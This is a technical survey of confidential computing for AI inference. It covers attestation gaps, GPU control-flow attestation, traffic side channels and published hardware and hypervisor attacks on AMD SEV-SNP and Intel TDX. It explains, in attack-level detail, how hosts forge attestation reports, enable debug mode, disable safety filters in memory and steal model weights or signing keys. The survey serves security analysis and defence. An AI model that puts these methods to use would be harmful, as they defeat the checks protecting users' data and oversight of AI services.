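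The rules that specify which software may run can also be wrong. In August, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies Contrast generates didn't detect every substituted container image. If an AI service kept its safety filter in a separate container, a similar flaw might let an intruder replace the filter. Even an unaltered filter can misclassify its input.

Faults in the client matter just as much, because the server's report doesn't cover the client. Cocos AI had replaced the standard certificate check in its TLS library with its own code, and Miladinovic and colleagues admit that a bug in that code could have left the connection completely unverified.

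Correct code can still work with false information. Suppose the clinic's model looks up a drug dose online. Attested software can show that it fetched the page from the intended website, but Allen and colleagues point out that it can't show that the page is right. Sardar and colleagues also warn that evidence of an AI agent's technical state doesn't show whether its permissions fit its task. An attested agent that books appointments might also have the right to delete patient records.

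### Takeover after launch

If an intruder exploits the faulty matrix routine after launch, later reports still contain the original measurement. TDX's run-time registers can record programs that load later, but they don't record a jump to the wrong place within a program already running.

Control-flow attestation tries to detect such jumps. Before deployment, the operator maps every permitted path through the program. As the program runs, added code records its path, and a verifier compares the record with the map. Earlier systems did this for CPUs, and WarpGuard, by researchers mostly at NVIDIA, extends the method to GPUs.

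A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each one would produce too much data. It runs them in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads all execute the same instruction. WarpGuard therefore has one active thread in each warp record the path for the others, which makes the log up to 32 times smaller. When threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another and WarpGuard logs each branch.

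The verifier also needs to know which GPU program the CPU started, and with what settings. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot with several approved vision models. An attacker could replace the obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports that the way is clear. Each program would still have the right hash and follow a permitted execution path. WarpGuard detects the swap by recording where in the CPU program each GPU program was launched, and a policy lists what may run from there.

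The team tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. They recreated a published attack in which an overflow sends the GPU to a function that adds 10 to a value instead of 1. The function belonged to the approved program, so checking the code's location did not reveal the attack. WarpGuard detected it because the program had no permitted path from the first function to the second.

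Logging only the start of each function slowed eight AI models by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and logging every block of instructions slowed them by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, and GPUs have no public hardware feature that could do the logging faster.

The prototype is far from protecting a large language model on a hostile host. It trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, so an intruder who took over a CVM's operating system could defeat it. It stores GPU logs where a hijacked GPU program may be able to alter them. It can't cover GPU programs that AI frameworks generate at runtime, and a person has to inspect the launch records.

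Even a finished version would miss some attacks on AI systems. For example, an intruder could change a safety filter's threshold in memory so that it approves everything, while the program still follows only permitted paths. Restarting a CVM from its approved image would remove changes made only in memory, but the operator would still have to fix the fault that let the intruder in.

### Where the machine is and who holds it

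A report can identify a chip, but it doesn't show where the chip is or who can open the server's case. The clinic may have a legal duty to keep patient data in one country. Location also affects security, because *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used physical access to forge Intel TDX reports. The blog *Move fast, make shit* points out that a cloud provider chooses where each job runs, so it could send a targeted customer to the one machine whose secrets it has extracted.

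The simplest defence is a list of approved chips. Cocos AI's policy file, for example, can specify an AMD chip's ID. The client then rejects reports from other machines, including any in an attacker's laboratory. But someone has to compile the list and update it as servers are replaced or moved. Sardar and colleagues list how a client obtains legitimate chip IDs among the main questions raised in the IETF discussion.

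*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al., 2025) proposes tying a CVM's report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module in the same physical server. If the cloud provider vouches for that module, the client can tell that the CVM is running on one of the provider's machines. The client still has to trust the provider to keep the machine in a guarded building.

Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, propose another method, in which servers at known locations send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 3 milliseconds after the challenge is sent must be within about 300 kilometres, allowing for the round trip. A dishonest operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

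This is useful only if the chip answers quickly. In Duddu and colleagues' tests, Intel SGX took 29 milliseconds to sign a report, which alone would add 2,900 kilometres to the possible distance. A key attested in advance could sign the reply faster, but anyone who stole it could answer from a computer near the timing server while the real chip was elsewhere.

A timing test can show that a chip is in or near a country, but not who owns the building or which government can give the owner orders. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

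### What the size and timing of replies reveal

An observer might learn the subject of the clinic's letter even if the connection ends at the right CVM in the right country. When a chatbot sends its reply piece by piece, TLS hides the text of each piece but not its approximate length. If a server sent each word separately, an observer could distinguish "no" from "metastasis" because "metastasis" is eight bytes longer. The intervals between messages also vary with the text and the model.

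Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), by McDonald and Bar Or, tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers sent 28 language models many rewordings of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the messages. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of money-laundering conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

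Real surveillance is harder because few people discuss any particular topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. The researchers estimated that at this ratio, for many models, the classifier could be set so strictly that every alarm was correct and still find 5 to 20% of the target conversations. An observer would miss most of them but could act on each alarm with some confidence. The observer needs access to the traffic, as an internet provider or a government may have, but doesn't need to break the encryption.

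A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the host carries the CVM's network traffic and sees the same sizes and times. Relays that hide the user's address make it harder to connect a topic with a person, but an observer on the clinic's own network would still know whose traffic it was.

The study tested three defences: adding random padding to each message, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures after the researchers contacted them.

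A service can hide more by sending the whole reply at once, as Jin and colleagues' guardrail system does. The observer then sees only the reply's total length and how long it took, but the user has to wait for the full reply. Padding every piece of a streamed reply to the same size hides the lengths but not the timing, and it weakens limits on outgoing bandwidth. An operator that pads each four-byte token to 32 bytes has to allow eight times as much outgoing traffic, and an intruder inside the CVM could hide stolen data in the padding.

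## How has malicious host software broken confidential virtual machines?

A host that can break into the CVM can expose the letter, even if the clinic's client verifies the report and the connection ends at the right machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken into CVMs with software alone, although CVMs are meant to keep out this kind of attacker. Most of the published attacks are on AMD's SEV-SNP. Five of them, by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploit the way AMD's security processor reads and writes memory.

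### AMD's security processor and the Reverse Map Table

The attacker in these studies controls the hypervisor. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, a hypervisor can read and write host memory, choose which physical memory holds each part of a guest, inject interrupts, and pause or resume the guest. Memory encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping two encrypted pages or restoring an old copy of one.

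AMD prevents such tricks with the Reverse Map Table (RMP). For every 4 KiB page of memory, the RMP records the page's owner and the address the owner uses for it. The processor checks the table when software accesses memory, and a component called the IOMMU checks it when devices such as GPUs do. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so a server with 1 TiB of memory needs a 4 GiB table. A table that large doesn't fit on the chip, so it is stored in ordinary memory, where the entries for its own pages stop the hypervisor from changing it.

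These entries give no protection until the security processor has filled them in. This small Arm core inside the chip runs firmware signed by AMD. It also keeps a "context page" for each CVM, which contains the launch measurement and the debug setting. It encrypts this page but cannot detect changes to the ciphertext, so only the RMP stops the hypervisor from overwriting it.

A hypervisor that gets past the RMP can therefore turn on debug mode in a CVM whose owner had turned it off. It can't compute the ciphertext for "debug on", but any change to the 16-byte block that holds the debug bit scrambles the block's decrypted contents. The bit then has a 50% chance of being on, so the attack should take two attempts on average. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 runs. Once debug mode is on, the hypervisor can have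 the security processor decrypt or change any of the guest's memory.

The clinic's client checks that debug mode is off, but the attacker can wait until after this check. The attacker can also pause the CVM, copy its memory, restore the original context page and let the CVM continue. A later report would again show debug mode off.

The hypervisor can also forge a measurement. It starts a harmless CVM and saves the encrypted measurement from its context page. It then starts a malicious CVM with its context page at the same physical address and pastes in the saved ciphertext. This works because the encryption depends only on the address and on a key that stays the same until the server restarts. The security processor then signs a report for the malicious CVM that contains the harmless CVM's measurement.

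Such a report would pass nearly all six of a careful verifier's checks. The signature is real, the measurement matches, and debug mode is off. The malicious CVM can also include the client's nonce and a hash of its own public key. Only the firmware version can reveal the malicious CVM, and only after AMD has fixed the flaw and the verifier requires the fixed version.

### Three attacks on the table's set-up

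*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploits a gap that occurs when the RMP starts protecting itself. While the security processor fills in the table, a temporary barrier blocks other writes to that part of memory. The barrier works at the memory controller, so the main processor cores can still write to their caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. The hypervisor puts a false RMP entry in a cache, and the cache writes it to memory after the barrier lifts. The RMP check does not catch the false entry because the check happens before data enters the cache.

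A single 8-byte write is enough for the attack if it changes the entry that protects the table itself. The attack worked every time and affects all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). According to the *Security Center* of server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD found that the cause is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events, and has released mitigations.

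Fabricked attacks the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects the cores, memory and devices. Routing registers determine which addresses lead to memory and which to a device. At start-up, the BIOS sets the routes to devices and then sends the security processor a request to lock them. The researchers removed this request from the BIOS. The security processor's firmware didn't check that the lock was on, so the hypervisor could still change the routes while the security processor was filling in the RMP.

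The researchers also found that the fabric checks the security processor's requests against the device routes first, even requests for memory. They set up a device route that sent requests for the RMP's addresses to a place where no device would respond. The security processor's writes never reached memory, so the RMP kept whatever the hypervisor had put there. The same trick failed on requests from the main cores, which the fabric sends to memory regardless of the device routes.

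Mior sends the security processor's reads and writes to a real device instead. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team used a graphics card. The team believes the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, and a card can return the expected values. The set-up therefore finished without errors, although part of the real table was still empty, including the entry that protects the table.

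The team tested Mior on one EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server processor. In all 1,000 attempts, over two test runs, it turned on debug mode in a CVM and read and changed the CVM's memory. In a separate test, a malicious CVM produced attestation reports with a harmless CVM's measurement. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a guest's memory. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machines to test.

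Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not remove it. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, groups it with other attacks that corrupt routing on the fabric. The team calls these interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA.

### Why AMD's threat model includes the BIOS

Fabricked and Mior need a modified BIOS as well as control of the hypervisor. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker with that much control, who could do anything on an ordinary server. AMD asks customers to trust only the hardware, the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions), the security processor's firmware and the CVM image. The motherboard maker writes much of the BIOS and the cloud provider installs it, so a customer who distrusts the provider can't trust the BIOS either.

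Schlüter and colleagues confirmed that SEV-SNP starts normally with an altered BIOS. Some motherboards have an extra chip that accepts only firmware signed by the board's maker, but SEV-SNP doesn't check for this chip, and large cloud providers often design their own motherboards.

As XCA points out, the underlying problem is that AMD designed the fabric when the BIOS and hypervisor were trusted. With SEV-SNP, AMD later stopped trusting them but still let them reconfigure the fabric.

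The need for BIOS access still matters when an operator ranks its risks. A dishonest cloud provider already has that access, but a remote intruder who has escaped from a container would have to gain it, such as through the flaw in MegaRAC controllers that let attackers alter firmware remotely. Mior also needs a PCIe device that the attacker controls, and AI servers usually contain several such devices. The tests do not show whether a GPU already in confidential mode would work.

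### Two attacks on a running server

BreakFAST requires control of only the hypervisor. It is a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a more privileged component into doing something the attacker isn't allowed to do. Components on AMD's chip have privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0 and the hypervisor has level 7, so the hypervisor can't change the most sensitive registers itself.

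*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can use the security processor to write to the registers of an internal chip component. The hypervisor starts its own confidential virtual machine (CVM) in debug mode, which is allowed. It then moves the component's address range so that it overlaps with this CVM's memory. When the hypervisor asks the security processor to write to that memory, the request passes every check, but the fabric delivers the data to the component's registers with level 0 privileges.

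The researchers used this to turn off the IOMMU's RMP checks, which took about 133 milliseconds and has to be done only once after each restart. An ordinary graphics card could then write to any CVM's context page. The researchers turned on debug mode in all 100,000 trials, the slowest of which needed 18 attempts and 25 milliseconds. Forging a measurement also worked every time. The attack succeeded on both a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor.

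*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that also requires control of only the hypervisor but doesn't redirect anything. Normally, when the security processor accesses memory, the hardware first checks whether a core's cache holds a newer version of the data. The hypervisor can turn this check off for the security processor by changing a setting. The security processor then reads outdated values from memory, and a core's cache can overwrite what the security processor has just written.

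To exploit this, the hypervisor first starts a copy of the victim's CVM with debug mode on and saves its context page. Once the victim's real CVM is running, the hypervisor puts the saved page in a cache and has the security processor create a new context page at that address. The security processor writes a blank page to memory, and the cache then overwrites it with the saved one. The security processor now accepts debug commands for the victim's CVM.

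The researchers also used Staleus to discard a guest's recent writes to memory. When they discarded the output of Linux's random number generator, the program that had asked for random numbers received the memory's old contents instead. If the program used these values to make a key, an attacker who knew the old contents could guess it. The clinic's encrypted connection would be at risk even if the attacker never used debug mode.

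AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious Staleus is. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates it 4.0 out of 10, counting a loss of integrity but not of secrecy, and says that exploiting it requires precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports a 100% success rate and full access to a guest's memory. The researchers' demonstration is better evidence of the danger than AMD's score. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates Fabricked 5.9, and AMD (2026) gives a BreakFAST flaw the same score, again without counting any loss of secrecy. The scores appear to cover the corruption of SEV-SNP's protections but not what a hypervisor can do next with debug commands. An operator that installs fixes only for high-scoring flaws could therefore leave its CVMs vulnerable to these attacks.

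Updates can't fully repair the damage if the attacker gets the chip's signing secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors use to derive their VCEK signing keys. Anyone with the secret should be able to derive the key for a newer firmware version and sign a report showing an update the server never received. Checking the firmware version, which can expose the other forgeries, would not expose this one.

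### StackWarp and Skyfall

Unlike the ETH Zurich attacks, which corrupt the records that protect a CVM, *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) interferes with the program inside it. It targets the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary values and the addresses it should return to after finishing a subtask. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. To save time, AMD processors track small changes to the pointer in a separate circuit, the stack engine.

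A core can run two threads at once, and they share some settings. The hypervisor can use the thread next to the guest's to switch the stack engine off and on, which shifts the guest's stack pointer by a predictable amount. Suppose a program stores "access denied" at position 1,000 and an unrelated nonzero number at 1,008. If the pointer is 8 too high when the program reads the result, the program gets the unrelated number and may treat it as "access granted". According to Giersfeld and colleagues' summary of the work, the attack can extract secrets and give an attacker higher privileges inside the CVM. AMD has issued microcode updates.

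The hypervisor never reads or writes the guest's encrypted memory in this attack, so the RMP has nothing to block. The launch measurement doesn't change.

Skyfall, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data left in the processor's cache. A cache has several slots that could hold a given piece of data. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a micro-tag, a short hash of the data's address, and checks the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same micro-tag. If the tag were the remainder after dividing by 16, for example, addresses 35 and 83 would both have tag 3. An attacker who reads address 83 might make the processor briefly work with the data from address 35. The processor discards the result when the full check fails, but the data can affect the timing of other operations, which the attacker measures.

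AMD had issued fixes for earlier attacks of this kind, called Transient Scheduler Attacks. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes micro-tags for physical and internal addresses, which the earlier work had not covered. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, the processor skips the usual clean-up and leaves part of the guest's saved state in its cache.

The team recovered a guest's register values and a disk encryption key this way. To capture the key, they changed the guest's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker can't change an attested kernel, but according to The Hacker News, the team thinks a hypervisor could use an existing tool, SEV-Step, to advance the guest in tiny steps until the key appears. This step is less well demonstrated than the leak itself. Skyfall doesn't change the guest or forge reports.

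### Side channels that vendors leave to their customers

AMD fixes some leaks but regards others as outside SEV-SNP's purpose. *CacheWarp* (2024), which describes an earlier attack on SEV-SNP, notes that AMD acknowledges that well-known cache attacks such as Prime+Probe are possible on every version of SEV. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of a cache with its own data, lets the guest run, and times how long the data takes to read again. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the guest used. If a program looks up a different table entry for each value of a secret, the pattern of slow reads can reveal the secret.

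Processor features meant to share a server fairly can leak information in the same way. They can limit or measure how much cache and memory bandwidth each program uses, and a hypervisor can apply these measurements to a confidential VM. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places all the techniques researchers reported outside the SEV-SNP threat model.

A hypervisor can also track which memory pages a guest uses by marking a page as unavailable and waiting for the guest to request it. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) applies this to programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format. It assumes that a customer sends a confidential program into a CVM through a secure channel, and that the attacker knows which standard software will run it. The attacker tries to recover the program's code from the pattern of page accesses. An operator's secret safety filter could leak this way. The filter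 would still work, but an attacker could study it for gaps.

The ciphertext itself also leaks information. SEV-SNP's encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. If a variable changes from "yes" to "no" and back, a hypervisor that reads the encrypted memory finds one ciphertext, then another, then the first again. It can't decrypt either, but it can detect when the value repeats.

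Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible ciphertext to extract neural network weights and user inputs. An accelerator with its own protected memory should limit the danger, because the hypervisor can't watch ciphertext there as it can in the CVM's memory. But the prompt still passes through CVM memory, as do the weights when the server loads them.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows how a malicious hypervisor can test guesses about a guest's secrets by comparing ciphertexts. The encryption mixes in the memory address, so equal data at different addresses normally has different ciphertexts. However, the hypervisor can have encrypted guest pages moved, which makes the hardware encrypt them again for the new address. The attacker gets the guest to store a guess, then moves pages so that the guess and the secret each occupy the same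 address in turn. If the ciphertexts match, the guess was right. The first step is easy with a public chatbot, since anyone can send it text to store in memory.

Ciphertext hiding should block attacks that depend on reading ciphertext, though Mior shows that it doesn't protect against a corrupted RMP. On processors without it, guests need their own defences. *StackWarp* (2026) notes that ciphertext, cache and contention attacks remain possible but that guest software can prevent them. To do so, encryption code has to use the same instructions and memory addresses whatever the key, and avoid repeated ciphertexts, for example by storing each secret with a fresh random value. Specialists have written much encryption code whose instructions and memory addresses don't depend on the key, but few people would write a tokeniser or an entire serving program that way, so prompts are harder to protect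 than keys.

### Intel TDX

Heckler, an attack that an ETH Zurich team published in 2024, works on Intel's TDX as well as SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes how the hypervisor injects interrupts, signals that make a processor stop its current work and run a handler. Guests need interrupts to communicate with devices, so both designs let the hypervisor send them. But some handlers change a register that the interrupted program is using. If an interrupt arrives just after a password check, the handler can overwrite the result "wrong password", and the attacker can gain root access to the CVM.

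The attack exploits how Linux responds to an unexpected interrupt, and Linux developers changed the kernel to stop it. An operator therefore needs an updated guest image, which has a new measurement, as well as updated processor firmware to fix other flaws.

TDXdown, by researchers at the University of Lübeck, also appeared in 2024. A hypervisor that can interrupt a guest after every instruction can measure side channels much more precisely. Intel's TDX module checks the time between interruptions to detect this. The researchers slowed the processor down so that a single instruction took long enough to look normal. They also found that the module's countermeasure revealed how many instructions the guest had executed, and they used that count to attack code that makes digital signatures. Intel changed the module to stop the first method. Programmers can defend against the second by making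 code execute the same number of instructions for every secret.

Google and Intel have reviewed TDX together twice. The first review, published in 2023, examined 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security flaws. The second, published in February 2026, covered version 1.5 and found five vulnerabilities, along with about three dozen lesser bugs and weaknesses. One of the five let a host put a CVM into debug mode while moving it to another server, which exposed the CVM's entire memory, as the ETH Zurich attacks on AMD also did. Intel has fixed the five vulnerabilities.

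Google had also reviewed AMD's security processor. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) includes an attack that weakens the RMP. According to Schlüter and colleagues, the review was also the first to propose turning on debug mode through the context page.

Fewer published software attacks break TDX completely, but this doesn't show that it is stronger. The Fabricked team also wanted to study Intel's start-up checks, but gave up because they are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published source code for its security processor's firmware and much of its start-up software, and the researchers used both to find their attacks. In its first TDX review, Google examined the danger from a malicious BIOS and found no weakness, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

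Intel's design avoids some specific problems. TDX doesn't depend on a separate security processor, so Staleus can't work on it. Giersfeld and colleagues could not determine whether an attack like BreakFAST would work on TDX. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged reports on TDX with a physical interposer, so it isn't ahead everywhere. The evidence is too thin to rank the two designs, and it suggests that TDX has been studied less. An operator that chooses TDX because fewer attacks on it are known may be exposed to flaws that nobody has found yet.

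### What the attacks would mean for an AI server

The ETH Zurich researchers attacked CVMs that had no confidential GPU, and used graphics cards only as attack tools. The implications for an AI service are therefore inferred from how the systems work.

An attacker who turned on debug mode could read the clinic's letter before the CVM sent it to the GPU. The attacker could also copy the key that decrypts the weights and the session keys that protect traffic to the GPU. The GPU's firewall would still block the host from accessing GPU memory. The attacker could disable a safety filter by writing to the CVM's memory, and this would not change the measurement in later reports.

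A forged report is more dangerous because the attacker can use any vulnerable machine, not just a server that the model owner uses, unless the KMS accepts only listed chips. The KMS would release the data key to the attacker's program, and the attacker could keep the weights permanently. If the attacker could also redirect the connection, the clinic's client would encrypt its letter for the same program. A transparency log would not help, because the forged report contains the measurement of a legitimate, logged image. A regulator who relied on such reports would believe that a filter was running when there was none.

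An attack that only reveals secrets can be enough to steal a model, even though it leaves the filter working. An attacker who already has the encrypted weights needs only the data key, which fits in a few registers. The attacker has to capture that key while the server is loading the weights, but can try to capture prompts all day as they arrive.

| Attack | Weights (inference) | Prompts (inference) | Enforcement code (inference) |
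|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Mior | Key copied from the CVM, or obtained from the KMS with a forged report | Read in the CVM, or sent to a false one | Altered in memory, or missing behind a forged report |
| Staleus | Key copied from the CVM | Read in the CVM; weak random numbers also endanger connections | Altered in memory |
| StackWarp, Heckler | Exposed if the attacker gains root access in the CVM | Exposed in the same way | A check might return the wrong result; root access allows any change |
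| Skyfall | Key exposed if caught in a register | Fragments, or the keys to a connection | Keeps working |
| Heracles and other ciphertext attacks | Parts that pass through CVM memory | Guessable or repeated pieces | Keeps working, though its decisions may leak |
| TDXdown | At risk if a leaked signing key gives access to the KMS | At risk if the attacker can impersonate the server | Keeps working |

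The next table summarises the published results. "Hypervisor" means full control of the host's software, without physical access.

| Attack | Published | Access needed | What is lost | Forged reports | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler (AMD and Intel) | 2024 | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity | No | Linux kernel changes |
| TDXdown (Intel) | 2024 | Hypervisor | Secrecy | No | New TDX module for single-stepping; careful programming for instruction counts |
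| Heracles (AMD) | 2025 | Hypervisor | Secrecy | No | Ciphertext hiding, or changes to guest software |
| RMPocalypse (AMD) | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity | Yes | AMD firmware |
| StackWarp (AMD) | January 2026 | Hypervisor, with two threads per core | Integrity, and secrecy as a result | No | AMD microcode |
| Fabricked (AMD) | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | Secrecy and integrity | Yes | Platform firmware, sent to server makers in late 2025 |
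| BreakFAST (AMD) | May 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity | Yes | Covered by AMD's May 2026 bulletin |
| Staleus (AMD) | June 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity | Probably possible, since the attack forges the page that holds the measurement | Platform firmware, sent to server makers in late 2025 |
| Mior (AMD) | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device | Secrecy and integrity | Yes | Firmware for SEV dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
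| Skyfall (AMD) | November 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrecy | No | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

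## What can an attacker do with brief physical access?

A technician who can open a server's case for a few minutes can attach devices that give an attacker more power than control of the hypervisor does. The processor encrypts a CVM's data before sending it to the memory modules, so an interposer, a device on the wires between them, picks up only ciphertext. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published five attacks that used cheap equipment to expose secrets or forge attestation reports without breaking the cipher. BadRAM alters a memory module, and the other four use an interposer. All five assume that the attacker also controls the host's software.

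### What server memory encryption gave up

Intel's earlier SGX, for personal computers, could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory, far too little for a large language model. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel raised the limit to 1 TB on servers by accepting weaker encryption. AMD made a similar compromise in SEV-SNP. Both companies' encryption lacks two properties, variation and freshness.

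Variation means that the same data looks different each time the processor encrypts it. Server processors encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks and mix in each block's address, but nothing that changes from one write to the next. A technical paper by Intel (2025) calls this method a codebook, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under a given key:

| Time | Data written to address 40 | Ciphertext in memory |
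|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | "approve" | 7C19 |
| 10:05 | "approve" | 7C19 |

Once an attacker works out that the ciphertext 7C19 means "approve" at a particular memory address, they can recognise it there from then on without the key. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory bus from doing so.

Freshness means that the processor can tell whether memory has returned the latest value. Without it, old ciphertext still decrypts as valid data:

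| Time | Data the processor writes to address 52 | Ciphertext in memory | Data the processor reads back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | "access allowed" | 3FA8 | "access allowed" |
| 10:05 | "access denied", but the write never arrives | 3FA8 | "access allowed" |

An attacker can also save 3FA8 and put it back later, which is called a replay.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, published in December 2024, bypasses the access checks that normally keep the host away from a CVM's ciphertext. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used $10 of off-the-shelf equipment to make this chip report a false size.

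Suppose a memory module has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, but reports that it has 16. The processor then treats addresses 8 to 15 as valid too. The module ignores the extra address bit, so address 13 leads to cell 5. If AMD's Reverse Map Table protects address 5 but not address 13, the host can read and overwrite cell 5 through address 13, which is called an alias.

The host still gets only ciphertext, but it can replay that ciphertext. Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how the attacker copies the launch measurement of a legitimate CVM over that of a backdoored one. The security processor then signs a false report, as it does in the software-only attacks on the Reverse Map Table.

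Some servers are vulnerable to BadRAM even without physical access. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists physical access as one of three routes. The others are full operating system rights on a server whose memory module doesn't comply with the standard, and control over the root of trust for BIOS updates. AMD gave the flaw a CVE number and a severity score of 5.3, and released firmware to mitigate it. Intel's firmware also checks for aliases at start-up, before it allows confidential computing.

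The same research group got past these start-up checks with Battering RAM, published in September 2025. Its interposer passes every signal through unchanged while the server starts and redirects addresses once the checks are over. The Hacker News reports that it costs under $50. The device works only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

On AMD machines, Battering RAM makes BadRAM's forged attestation reports possible again. On Intel's SGX, it also lets the attacker read and change protected data, because server versions of SGX use one key for all SGX programs on the machine, whereas AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each CVM's memory with its own key. An attacker can save a victim's SGX ciphertext and restore it at the same address once the host has assigned that address to the attacker's own SGX program. The processor then decrypts it for the attacker.

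### How TEE.fail stole a signing key

WireTap, published around the same time, exploits the missing variation. Its interposer reads DDR4 traffic without changing it. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that the researchers recovered the key of Intel's quoting enclave, the SGX program that signs attestation reports. Keysight (2025), a test equipment maker, puts the cost of the set-up at about $1,000.

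Much of the same team extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and published it as TEE.fail in October 2025. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing server memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues kept it under $1,000, mostly by buying outdated laboratory equipment second-hand. They observed the memory of machines with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors.

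On the Intel machine, they targeted the provisioning certification enclave, whose key certifies the quoting enclave's key. To sign something, the certification enclave picks a secret one-time number, k, and uses it in a long calculation. To save time, it first builds a table with one entry for each possible short piece of k, then works through k piece by piece and looks up the matching entries.

The attacker knows what the table contains, because its values are public and the program always fills it in the same order. The interposer records the ciphertext of each entry as the program writes it. Suppose the pieces are two bits long:

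| Piece of k | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the table entry | A7 | 3C | E1 | 58 |

If the program later uses the entries with ciphertexts 3C and E1, the attacker learns without decrypting anything that the secret number k is 0110 in binary, which is 6.

Knowing k is enough to calculate the private key. In ECDSA, a standard signature method, the private key d and the one-time number k satisfy this rule:

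s × k = z + r × d (mod n)

Here, n is a fixed public number, z comes from the hash of the signed message, and r and s make up the signature. "Mod n" means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by n. Without k, nobody can solve the equation for the private key d, because every possible d has a matching k. In a toy example with n = 23, z = 3, r = 4 and s = 9, an attacker who knows that k is 6 computes 9 × 6 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. So 3 + 4d must also leave 8. The only d below 23 that works is 7, since 3 + 4 × 7 = 31.

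Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to steal the key. They used it to certify their own signing key in place of the quoting enclave's, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

The machine they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", meaning it had all of Intel's security updates. A check for old firmware therefore would not catch the forgeries. The forgeries would pass the other checks too, because the attacker fills in every field. Unless someone revokes the stolen key's certificate or the verifier accepts only listed machines, the attacker could redirect a client and it would encrypt the patient's letter for an ordinary program on an ordinary computer.

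TEE.fail also works on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on. There, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a CVM. OpenSSL's signing code is written so that its timing doesn't depend on the key, but this doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts. The stolen keys belonged to the software in the CVM, not to AMD's attestation system, so an attacker could use them to impersonate that software but not to sign an attestation report.

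### Passing NVIDIA attestation without protection

TEE.fail doesn't compromise the key a GPU uses to sign its own report, but a verifier relies on the CPU's report to show that approved code has checked which GPU the CVM is using. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report and forward a valid report from a genuine confidential GPU in another machine. Both signatures are then valid, but the model runs on an ordinary GPU that the host can read.

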